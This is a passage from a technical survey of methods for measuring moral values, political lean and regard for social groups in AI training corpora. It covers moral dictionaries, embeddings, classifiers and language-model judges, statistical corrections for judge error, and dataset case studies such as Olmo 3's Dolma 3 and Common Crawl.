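Only the first and last sentences tell children to obey. The second negates the first but gets the same score. Scoring software often makes this harder to fix by first discarding very common words, and the standard lists of such words usually include "no" and "not". In the third sentence, the writer quotes a rule in order to reject it. The fourth uses "order" and "duty" in senses unrelated to obedience. Graded scores help a little here, because they can give an ambiguous word such as "order" a low weight. They don't help with the last sentence, which makes perhaps the firmest demand of the five but uses no word on the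 list. Zangari and colleagues warn that word lists often miss moral judgements that depend on context.

The eMFD's sentiment scores measure tone, so they can't reliably separate support for a moral foundation from opposition to it. A columnist who is furious about disobedient pupils, for example, will use many negative words while supporting authority. The software's documentation nevertheless describes positive values as upholding a foundation and negative values as violating it.

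The software can also analyse grammar to find who performs a moral action and who receives it. In "The United States condemned North Korea", it would link "condemned" to the United States as the actor. This helps researchers study how a corpus portrays governments or ethnic groups, but it doesn't show whether the writer agrees with the condemnation.

Checking matches by hand catches some of these errors. *Morality Codebook*, a guide for people who check a dictionary's matches in song lyrics, tells them to ignore the computer's result and decide from the surrounding words whether the keyword's literal meaning relates to any foundation. An auditor could check 100 uses of each common word this way and drop the words that are usually irrelevant. This would remove sentences like the one about the nurse, but it cannot recover moral claims the list missed.

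### Length, topic and the choice of dictionary

Document length can distort the results even if every match is correct. Suppose 1 word in 200 is on the list and matches occur independently. A 50-word forum post then has a 22 percent chance of containing at least one match (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), while a 1,000-word article has a 99 percent chance. An auditor who counts documents with at least one moral word would conclude that articles are far more moral than posts, although both use moral words at the same rate. Dividing the number of matches by document length removes this bias but makes the scores of short texts erratic, because one match in a ten-word post produces a score of 10 percent.

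Differences in topic are harder to deal with. When the eMFD's developers tested it on news articles, scores for care and harm were higher in articles about killing (a correlation of 0.36) and wounding (0.28). They took this as a sign that the dictionary works, which is reasonable if the aim is to detect morally relevant subjects. But an audit of values can mistake a text's subject for its values. Adding war reporting to a dataset will probably raise the dataset's care score, even if the reporters never express an opinion about the war. A fairer comparison would use articles on the same topic from each source.

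The choice of dictionary also affects the results. When the developers compared eMFD scores with scores from version 2.0 on the same articles, the correlation was 0.62 for harm, but only 0.32 for degradation and 0.16 for betrayal. The two dictionaries would therefore rank documents for betrayal in very different orders, even though both scores would have the same label.

An auditor can also use a dictionary based on a different moral theory. *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* uses crowd annotation to build one for morality as cooperation, a rival to moral foundations theory. Its developers compared it with earlier dictionaries, including the eMFD, in ten tests on material such as news, diaries, presidential speeches and films, and it did better in most. It would suit an auditor interested in property or family obligations, which moral foundations theory doesn't cover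 separately.

### Comparing a text with a whole list

Embedding methods can score a text that contains no word from the list. A word embedding is a vector (a list of numbers) that software learns from a large corpus, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. For example, "teacher" and "pupil" have similar vectors because people write about them in the same contexts.

*Dictionaries and distributions* (2018) introduced distributed dictionary representation, which compares a text with a dictionary by similarity of meaning. The auditor averages the vectors of all the words on the list to get D, and the vectors of all the words in the text to get T. The score is the cosine similarity of the two:

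cos(D, T) = (D · T) / (‖D‖ ‖T‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real word vectors often have about 300 numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the authority list averages to (0.8, 0.2), and the sentence about sitting down, which got zero from the word list, averages to (0.4, 0.6). Their similarity is 0.44 / (0.825 × 0.721) = 0.74. A recipe at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.35. The method correctly ranks the sentence above the recipe, but the recipe still scores above zero, so a score means little until the auditor knows what unrelated text usually gets.

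The method is useful when the words on a list are rare. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* represented moral disgust with an average word vector because words such as "sin" and "pervert" seldom appeared in its news corpus. Comparing this vector with those for the names of social groups also shows how closely the corpus associates each group with disgust, which a count of disgust words would not show.

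Negation and quotation remain problems, because adding "no" to a sentence hardly moves the average. Opposites cause trouble too. People write about obeying and disobeying in much the same contexts, so the two words often have similar vectors. Kirgis used a method that subtracts one from the other. For each foundation m, the average vector of the vice words is taken away from that of the virtue words, which gives an axis from vice to virtue:

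Aₘ = V̄ₘ⁺ − V̄ₘ⁻.

Each word in a text then gets a score for its cosine similarity with the axis. Kirgis wanted to measure how strongly language models invoked each foundation when justifying their moral judgements, so the final formula squares each word's distance from a baseline and averages the results. Squaring discards the direction, so "obedience" and "rebellion" can both raise the score for authority. To find out which pole a text leans towards, an auditor can average the scores without squaring them.

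All these scores combine words from the text under audit with distances learned from whatever text the embedding's developers used. If they used newspapers, "sick" will probably lie near "ill", and the scores will overstate how much a gaming forum discusses illness if its users say "sick" to mean "excellent". To measure how a particular dataset uses words, an auditor has to train an embedding on that dataset. *A linguistic analysis of dehumanization toward substance use* took a similar approach. It built 35 yearly vectors for moral disgust from news articles and compared each with that year's vectors for words about substance use. A change in similarity over time therefore reflects the news text, though a newspaper can put drug users and disgust in the same sentence to criticise the association.

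### The word embedding association test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure how quickly people pair concepts, such as flowers with pleasant words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, designed an equivalent for word embeddings. It compares two sets of target words, X and Y, by their similarity to two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w is

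s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B,

and the effect size is

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a corpus associates obedience more with family and school than with the economy. X contains "teacher" and "parent", Y contains "manager" and "landlord", A lists obedience words and B lists defiance words. If the associations are 0.20 and 0.10 for the words in X, and −0.05 and −0.15 for the words in Y, the means differ by 0.25. The standard deviation of the four associations is 0.135, so d is 1.86.

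The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets of words separate, but not how strong the associations are or how many documents express them. If all four associations were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.86, because the standard deviation would shrink too. That value is well above 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call a large effect, and close to 2, the maximum for sets of equal size. With only four words, however, a high score can easily occur by chance. The researchers therefore calculate how often random regroupings of the target words would produce a larger difference, and most of their tests use at least eight words on each side.

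Caliskan and colleagues found every human bias they looked for. Flower names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insect names were (d = 1.50), and European American names more strongly than African American names (d = 1.41). The strength of 50 occupations' association with women also correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs. An embedding can therefore reflect facts about society as well as prejudice, and an auditor cannot tell from the test which kind of text produced an association. For example, "Most nurses are women" and "nursing is women's work" would both move "nurse" towards the female words.

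The researchers used vectors that the developers of GloVe, an embedding method, had already trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, so their results describe that text as GloVe represents it. They got similar results with another corpus and method, which makes it less likely that the biases come from GloVe itself, but the biases may differ in a filtered dataset such as Olmo 3's. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) notes that these tests measure the geometry of an embedding, and that researchers presume the underlying text has the same bias.

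An auditor can test that presumption by training several embeddings on the dataset with different random starting points and checking whether the effect persists. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presents a method for tracing a bias back to its sources in the training corpus, so that an auditor can read the documents responsible.

### The moral direction

Word vectors represent phrases poorly. "Killing time" is harmless, but it contains a word that would be on any list of harms. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) used BERT, an early language model, to embed whole sentences. They put positive, neutral and negative verbs, such as "help" and "steal", into several questions each, of the form "Should I steal?". They averaged the question embeddings for each verb, then used principal component analysis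 to find the direction along which these averages varied most, which they called the moral direction, m. A phrase with embedding u scores u · m, rescaled so that "killing people" scores −1.

To test the direction, the researchers asked 29 students and 234 people online the same questions about actions. A score of 1 means everyone answered yes to "Should I …?", and −1 means everyone answered no.

| Action | BERT's score | Students | Online participants |
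|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Across all the questions, BERT's scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online participants'. The direction also identified the more acceptable of two similar statements 84 percent of the time, in pairs such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. These results are impressive for a method that needs only a short list of verbs, but individual scores can still be badly wrong, as they were for eating meat and helping old people.

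The result depends on which verbs and which sentence encoder the researchers used. The direction explained only 26 percent of the variation among the verbs. When they chose verbs at random, its correlation with people's answers was moderate at best and sometimes absent, so some of the moral content came from how they selected the verbs. With a different sentence encoder, they found no single clear direction. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022) repeated the procedure with several models and found a good correlation with people's answers only for models trained to represent the meaning of whole sentences.

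A direction may also capture something that only correlates with morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined a direction that separates moral statements from other normative ones in the activations of 14 models. Adding the direction made every model more likely to call something a moral matter. When the researchers asked the models for a judgement instead, the direction mostly added a negative tone and had no effect specific to moral cases.

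The moral direction is therefore mainly evidence about the embedding model. BERT was trained mostly on English books and Wikipedia, so Schramowski and colleagues expect it to reflect English-speaking cultures. An auditor could use it to score every sentence in another dataset, but a low average would show only that the dataset discusses many actions that the writers of BERT's training text seem to disapprove of. For example, a newspaper that reports many crimes might score lower than a manual for thieves that avoids the word "steal".

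### How the methods compare with human labels

*Moral Association Graph* compared three automatic methods with the eMFD's crowd scores on 1,500 to 1,900 words per foundation. One used Word2Vec word embeddings, another asked the language model GPT-3.5 for scores, and the third, which gives the paper its name, used a network of words that people associate with each other. The table shows the correlations.

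| Foundation | Word associations | Word2Vec | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Authority | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Loyalty | 0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 |

All the correlations are weak, and the one for loyalty is in the wrong direction. This may be partly due to the crowd scores, because a word's score depends on the news stories in which the participants happened to see it. Even so, an auditor should not assume that word vectors can be used to distinguish the foundations.

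In Becker and colleagues' German corpus, every passage contained a word from their moral dictionary, but most passages did not moralise. If the aim is to find moralising, most of the dictionary's matches were false alarms, though a looser definition of moral content would reduce that share.

Large language models do much better. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of texts expressing a value that they recognise and the share of other texts that they correctly reject. Averaged over models and datasets, they scored from 80 percent for fairness to 85 percent for care, while human annotators averaged 67 to 76 percent. The study estimated the correct labels statistically, so a person could be marked wrong for an unusual but reasonable view. These scores can't be compared directly with those for word lists, which come from other texts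 and tasks. But the models process the whole sentence, so they can at least respond to negation and quotation marks.

Trained classifiers are another alternative, but they need labelled data. The comparison in *Less Is Moral* (2026) includes a version of the language model GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on 30,000 labelled texts. The paper also notes that standard classifiers for the foundations predict only whether a foundation is present, and that the model MoralBERT is unusual in separating virtues from vices. The older dictionaries also list virtue and vice words separately, although a vice word can appear in a text that condemns the vice.

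### When to use a word list

A word list is still useful when there is too much text for any other method, because a program only has to look up each word in a table to score a document. *A 3.5 Year 634-Million Article Historical Backfile* describes how the GDELT Project, which monitors the world's news, applied the eMFD to more than 634 million articles in 65 languages. The program converted each article to lower case, removed the punctuation, split the text into words and looked them up. GDELT calls this matching simplistic. The same procedure could cover all of Olmo 3's pretraining mix and show which websites or topics contain the most language about purity, for example. The auditor could then sample those parts more heavily and label the documents with a better method.

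A list is also the right tool when the question is about the words themselves. If a developer wants to know whether a filter has removed religious vocabulary, counting that vocabulary gives an exact answer. (Some developers also use word lists to decide which documents to delete, which a later section discusses.)

Comparing two versions of one corpus is a more subtle case. Suppose a list flags a fraction t of the documents that endorse deference to authority and a fraction f of those that don't. If the true share of endorsing documents is p, the share that the list flags is

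q = tp + f(1 − p).

With t = 0.6, f = 0.1 and a true share of 5 percent, the list flags 12.5 percent of documents, which is 2.5 times the true share. If a filter reduces the true share to 3 percent, the list flags 11.5 percent. The errors partly cancel when the two results are compared, because the change in q is (t − f) times the change in p. The flagged share correctly falls, but by one percentage point instead of two.

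This works only if t and f stay the same. For example, the filter might remove news reports that quote politicians demanding obedience, which lowers f from 0.10 to 0.09 but leaves the true share at 5 percent. The list then flags 11.55 percent of documents, almost the same figure as before, even though endorsement is no rarer. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor can hand-label a sample of flagged and unflagged documents from each version and estimate t and f separately. A few hundred documents would be too few here, because f differs by only one percentage point. The auditor would need several thousand labels, or could look directly at the documents the filter removed.

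## Classifying documents at scale

An auditor can use a few thousand hand-labelled documents to estimate what millions more contain if a program labels the rest. The program may be a classifier, which learns from the hand labels, or a general language model prompted to act as a judge. The auditor has to compare some of the program's labels with human ones to work out how often it errs, then correct the final count. If a value is rare, the share of documents that express it can be a small fraction of the program's original figure after correction.

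### Training a classifier

In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) trained a separate classifier for each virtue and vice in moral foundations theory. They started from BERT and used about 36,000 hand-labelled posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook, keeping a fifth for testing. Each classifier outputs the probability that its virtue or vice is present in a post, and training adjusts the classifier's parameters to bring these probabilities closer to the human labels.

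Only 715 posts, or 2 percent, had the purity label, so a classifier that never predicted purity would be right 98 percent of the time. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied each error by N/N꜀, where N is the number of posts and N꜀ is the number in the same class. Missing a purity post therefore counted about 50 times as much as a false alarm. This helps a classifier find rare values, but it also makes false alarms more likely, so counting its positive labels will probably overstate how common a rare value is.

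Accuracy falls on unfamiliar kinds of text. When Preniqi and colleagues tested their best version on posts from the three platforms it was trained on, its average F1 was 0.48, against 0.31 for GPT-4 with a simple prompt. When they trained it on only Twitter and Reddit and tested it on Facebook posts about vaccination, it scored 0.24 and GPT-4 scored 0.25. Human labellers disagreed a lot about the Facebook posts (kappa 0.32), so noisy labels may account for some of the fall.

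Later comparisons show a similar pattern. The table gives results from *Less Is Moral* for three systems. Mformer is a set of five classifiers trained on 87,135 tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences. CHARM is a larger fine-tuned model trained on 30 percent of the same material plus some tweets with more detailed labels. GPT-4o mini was given a prompt and no moral training. The scores are AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random text containing a foundation above a random text without it. Guessing would score 0.5.

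| Kind of text | Mformer | CHARM | Prompted GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Reddit comments | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| News sentences | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Short rules of conduct | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Psychologists' vignettes | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The trained systems beat the prompted model in the first three rows, where the text is similar to their training data. On the other three kinds of text, the prompted model equals or beats Mformer and roughly matches CHARM. A pretraining corpus includes product pages, sermons, court rulings and many other documents unlike any of these test sets, so the auditor has to test any system again on documents from the corpus.

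### Prompting a language model as a judge

A prompted judge needs no training data, but its accuracy depends on the prompt. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that asking about all the moral foundations at once worked much better than asking about each one separately. On Reddit comments, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity. The labels tend to occur together, and the researchers got a similar improvement by asking about one foundation while telling the model its labels for the others. Adding definitions, examples or a request for reasoning did not significantly improve the results further.

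A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. Ceron and colleagues tried 14 prompts for classifying news articles as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. One prompt gave Llama 3.3 70B its best F1 score, 0.72, and GPT-5.4 mini its worst, 0.49.

Judges also err in different directions. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models' responses respect human rights, ChatGPT wrongly flagged acceptable responses more often than it missed violations, while Grok, Gemini and Fanar did the opposite. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by about 20 to 1 with one prompt and 5 to 1 when the prompt included examples. Two auditors could therefore flag different shares of the same dataset because one added examples to the prompt.

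Evidence conflicts on whether judges miss moral content. Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, found that prompted models missed most posts expressing loyalty or sanctity. GPT-4o mini missed 90 percent of the Reddit comments labelled as sanctity. *Beyond Human Judgment*, by contrast, reports that models miss fewer cases than human annotators do, with slightly more false alarms. The studies defined the correct labels differently, which probably explains part of the difference. Skórski and Landowska counted a moral foundation as present if even one annotator had marked it, which makes a cautious judge appear to miss many cases, whereas *Beyond Human Judgment* estimated the correct labels statistically.

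A judge may also have moral or political leanings. Kirgis found that models' moral judgements differ more from those of Americans as the models become more capable, so a stronger model is not necessarily a more neutral judge. These leanings may not affect its classifications, however, because a model could recognise appeals to purity well without giving purity much weight in its own moral judgements. An auditor can check for bias by comparing the judge's error rates for opposing positions. If it recognises 90 percent of the arguments for stricter immigration rules but only 70 percent of those for looser ones, its raw counts will overstate the relative support for stricter rules.

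### Thresholds, document length and cost

Turning a classifier's probabilities into labels requires a threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms but misses more true cases. Some researchers set the threshold by rank. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* counted the top-scoring 20 percent of posts in one study of online arguments as containing a moral foundation. Chen and colleagues used the top 5 percent in a dataset where most labels were rare. Setting the threshold by rank is a reasonable way to compare groups of texts, but it can't show how common a value is, because the researchers fixed the share in advance.

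Small classifiers have trouble with long documents. MoralBERT processes at most 150 tokens, which is enough for most posts but covers only the opening of a long essay. An auditor can divide the essay into passages and classify each one, but longer documents are then more likely to trigger a false alarm, as they are with word lists.

Large language models can process whole documents, but they are slow and expensive to run on a full training set. Ceron and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor for every 100,000 documents. At that speed, Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents would take one processor about 266 years. Skórski and Landowska report May 2025 prices of $0.15 per million input tokens for GPT-4o mini and $3 for Claude Sonnet 4. At those prices, processing Olmo 3's full pretraining mix once would have cost about $890,000 with GPT-4o mini and $18 million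 with Claude Sonnet 4. Auditors therefore classify a sample, or use a large model to label some text and train a small, fast classifier on its labels.

### Correcting for classifier error

The formula given earlier for word lists, q = tp + f(1 − p), applies to any classifier. As before, q is the flagged share and p the true share. The usual names for t and f are the recall (the share of true cases that the classifier flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of other documents that it flags). Solving for p gives

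p = (q − f) / (t − f).

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models, with t and f measured on human-labelled examples.

Skórski and Landowska's figures show why an uncorrected share is risky. When Claude Sonnet 4 labeled Reddit comments for authority, it had a recall of 42.7 percent and a false-positive rate of 14.4 percent. Annotators had found authority in 19.2 percent of the comments. At those rates, the model would flag 8.2 percent of all comments correctly and 11.6 percent wrongly. The total, 19.8 percent, is almost exactly the true share, even though most of the flags are wrong. With the same error rates, the model would flag 15 percent of comments in a dataset where only 2 percent express authority.

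The correction needs a reasonably good judge. Its denominator, t − f, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one. In the Reddit example J is 0.28, so a one-point error in the observed share becomes a 3.5-point error in the corrected one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns against reusing error rates from other material. When the model Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Applying the same correction to both models can rank the worse one higher. An auditor who compares two corpora using a single pair of error rates runs the same risk.

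Another method, PPI++, works better with weak judges in Fiedler's simulations. The auditor labels a random sample of the corpus by hand and then makes a small adjustment:

p = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in the corpus − judge's share in the sample).

The number λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's labels are uninformative, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels, so a bad judge does little harm.

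### Political content in six datasets

Ceron and colleagues used judges to measure the political content of the training data of three model families. They excluded each dataset's code and mathematics sections, along with non-English documents, and classified a sample of the rest. In the table, the ratio is the number of left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

| Dataset | Used for | Documents | Left | Right | Ratio |
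|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 midtraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example responses | Olmo 3 fine-tuning | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Olmo 3 fine-tuning | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

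Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the gap was widest in the fine-tuning data, which contained the least political material. Many documents on both sides covered the same subjects, such as the federal government, climate and China. Left-leaning documents more often covered racial and sexual minorities, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones more often covered taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

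Two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, classified every document. If one model labeled a document left or right and the other labeled it neutral, the document got the political label. If one labeled it left and the other right, it got Gemma's label. This rule is meant to miss fewer political documents, though it produces more false alarms. Fine-tuned classifiers did worse on the news articles used for testing, with F1 scores of 0.50 and 0.59, compared with 0.73 for the two models combined.

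The prompt instructed the judges to consider a document's vocabulary, its political positions and what it emphasised or left out. It defined left and right by the views of American Democrats and Republicans, and listed "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one. But "estate tax" is also the ordinary legal name, so a judge that followed the list literally might count a neutral guide to inheritance as left-leaning.

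The researchers tested the pair of judges on 2,923 news articles and on 145 documents from Olmo's pretraining data. Precision is the share of a judge's labels that are correct.

| Test set | Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Left | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| News articles | Neutral | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| News articles | Right | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Pretraining documents | Left | 0.97 | 0.81 |
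| Pretraining documents | Right | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Recall was lower for left-leaning text in both tests, so the researchers suggest that they may have underestimated the left-leaning share. But false positives raise the estimate, so lower recall alone doesn't show that it was too low.

### What the error rates do to the left-leaning share

About 94 percent of the documents in the Dolma 3 sample were labelled neutral, so even a low false-positive rate would produce many wrong labels. The next table corrects the 3.84 percent figure using the recall of 0.81 measured on the pretraining documents. The false-positive rates in the table are illustrative because the tests did not measure the rate for ordinary documents in the corpus.

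| Assumed false-positive rate | Corrected left-leaning share | Left labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.7% | 100% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 75% |
| 2% | 2.3% | 49% |
| 3% | 1.1% | 23% |

This problem does not show up on a balanced test set. Suppose a judge with a recall of 81 percent and a false-positive rate of 3 percent classifies 100 left-leaning documents and 100 others. It labels 81 of the first group and 3 of the second as left-leaning, so its precision is 96 percent. In the corpus, where the other documents far outnumber the left-leaning ones, the same judge's precision would be 23 percent.

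The pretraining test set was even less representative. It contained 81 left-leaning documents, 64 right-leaning ones and no neutral ones, so only a right-leaning document could be a false positive for "left". The precision of 0.97 therefore does not measure how often the judges mistake neutral documents, such as recipes or tax guides, for left-leaning ones.

The news test included neutral articles, although the researchers reduced their number to match the left-leaning ones. Its precision and recall imply that the judges wrongly labelled about 8 percent of the other articles as left-leaning. This rate can't apply to Dolma 3, where the judges gave that label to only 3.84 percent of all documents. Putting it into the formula would produce a negative share, which, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes, happens whenever the observed share is below the false-positive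 rate. The false-positive rate is probably much lower in the corpus because most neutral web pages have nothing to do with politics. It must be below about 4 percent, but the corrected share depends on its exact value.

The ratio of left to right is also sensitive to these errors. If the judges wrongly labelled 1.9 percent of documents as left-leaning and none as right-leaning, the imbalance in Dolma 3 would disappear, with both corrected shares at about 2.4 percent. Such lopsided errors may be unlikely, but the tests cannot rule them out.

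Ceron and colleagues also compared the sources of the documents. In Dolma 3, 1.09 percent came from news outlets that publish more left-leaning than right-leaning articles, and 0.20 percent from outlets that do the reverse. This supports their finding only weakly, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list were left-leaning.

An auditor could check the labels directly with little work by having people read 500 of the documents labelled left-leaning in the Dolma 3 sample. If 375 of the labels were correct, the precision would be 75 percent, with a margin of error of about four points, and correctly labelled left-leaning documents would make up 2.9 percent of the sample. A second check, of documents without that label, would show how much to add for the ones the judges missed.

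### Comparing the data with the models

Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the data with those of the models. GPT-5.4 mini labelled documents as supporting or opposing each of the eight policy issues listed earlier. In a test on 200 hand-labelled documents, its average precision was 78 percent and its average recall 84 percent. With S supporting and O opposing documents, a dataset's stance on an issue is

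(S − O) / (S + O),

which runs from −1 (all oppose) to 1 (all support). The table shows the results for RefinedWeb.

| Issue | Support | Oppose | Stance | Supporting it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 | left |
| Liberal society | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 | left |
| Welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 | left |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 | left |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 | right |
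| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 | right |
| Restraint in public finances | 287 | 689 | −0.41 | right |
| Free-market economy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 | right |

To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from online tools that help European voters choose a party, such as a proposal for free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. They worded each statement six ways, including a negation and a reversal, paired each version with 12 sets of instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination. The 2,160 answers per statement show whether a model agrees consistently or just reacts to the wording. The researchers again averaged over the statements on each issue to get a stance from −1 to 1.

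They then calculated the correlation between each model's eight stances and those of its training data.

| Model | Data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after training on examples | Example responses | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
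| Olmo 3 final version | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average is high, at 0.88, but there are several reasons to be cautious about concluding that the models took their politics from their data.

Each coefficient is based on only eight points, which is why the intervals are wide. Five of the seven coefficients come from versions of Olmo 3, so they are not independent confirmations. Pythia's coefficient is not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers.

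The wording of the issues raises the correlation too. Supporting the policy is the left-leaning position on four issues and the right-leaning position on the other four, so any left-leaning dataset or model will tend to have four positive and four negative stances. Suppose a model took the left-leaning side of every issue with equal strength, scoring 0.5 on the first four issues in the RefinedWeb table and −0.5 on the rest. Its correlation with RefinedWeb would be 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon2's, even though its scores don't reflect which issues RefinedWeb treats most one-sidedly. A stricter test would score every issue so that a positive number means left-leaning, then check whether a model leans furthest left on the same issues as its data.

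The corpora are also very similar to one another. The average correlation between the stances of the four pretraining and midtraining datasets is 0.96, and between RefinedWeb and The Pile it is 0.997. This limits how much a model's correlations with them can differ. If a model correlates at a with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at b with another, the model's correlation with the second corpus must lie within

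ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For Falcon2, a is 0.88 and b is 0.997, so its correlation with The Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91, even though its developers did not train it on The Pile. A high correlation between a model and its own corpus is therefore poor evidence that this particular corpus shaped the model.

Ceron and colleagues say that the correlation does not establish causation. Their results show that data and models lean the same way on most issues, and that the Olmo 3 base model already leans that way before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone is unlikely to have produced the pattern. Only experiments that alter the data can show how much a model's stance would change with its data, and a later section covers them.

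### Regard for social groups in Common Crawl

The same methods can measure how a corpus describes groups of people. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. They sampled more than 3 million English documents and searched them for 97 words that can describe a person's race, religion, nationality, disability or similar attributes.

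Many matches were irrelevant, such as "blind" in "blind date" when the intended sense was a person who cannot see. The researchers used a large model, Mixtral 8x22B, to classify 1,000 sentences for each word, then trained a small classifier on those labels to remove irrelevant matches from the rest. The small classifier's agreement with Mixtral was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.59, but people who labelled a few of the words agreed with each other and with the models about equally well.

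A second classifier then labelled each remaining sentence as showing positive, neutral or negative regard for the person or group. Like the first, it was trained on labels from Mixtral 8x7B. Its F1 was 0.82, averaged equally over the three labels, but the correct answers in that test came from two Mixtral models. The score therefore measures how well the small classifier reproduces those models' labels, and would not reveal a bias it shares with them. The researchers acknowledge that Mixtral's judgements may be biased.

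Among the racial and ethnic groups, white people had the highest share of negative sentences, at more than 20 percent. This does not necessarily mean that the writers were hostile to white people. One sentence counted as negative reported that three white males had attacked a man and made racist comments, which is a claim about those attackers, not about white people in general. Writers may also mention that someone is white mainly when race matters to the story, as in reports of racist violence, and rarely in ordinary descriptions.

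Udagawa and colleagues argue that a fair dataset should have a similar balance of regard for every group. They removed negative sentences until these made up at most 1 percent of the sentences about each group. The word "supremacist" then appeared in sentences about white people at 19 percent of its previous rate, and "terrorist" in sentences about Arabs at 46 percent. They did not train a model on the filtered data. The filter would also remove accurate reports of racist attacks, so a developer who wants a model to know about such attacks might prefer to target only sentences that generalise about a group. That would require a classifier to distinguish claims about a group from reports about one of its members, which the three regard labels do not do.

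## Predicting a fine-tuning dataset's effect from model activations

Word lists and classifiers produce the same value profile whichever model a developer plans to train, because they measure only the text. But what a model learns from the text also depends on how it already behaves. A thousand examples of deferring to safety rules will barely change a model that always defers to them, but might greatly change one that usually ignores those rules. Several recent methods therefore run a fine-tuning dataset through the model the developer intends to train and use its activations to predict the effect of training.

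Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for that token. As with embeddings, we can treat each list as a point in space and look for meaningful directions.

### Building a value vector

A value vector is a direction that leads from text without a value towards text that expresses it. Researchers usually find one as Kirgis found the axis from vice to virtue, by subtracting one average from another, but with activations in place of word vectors:

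v = mean activation with the value − mean activation without it.

Researchers often divide v by its length so that they can compare vectors for different values.

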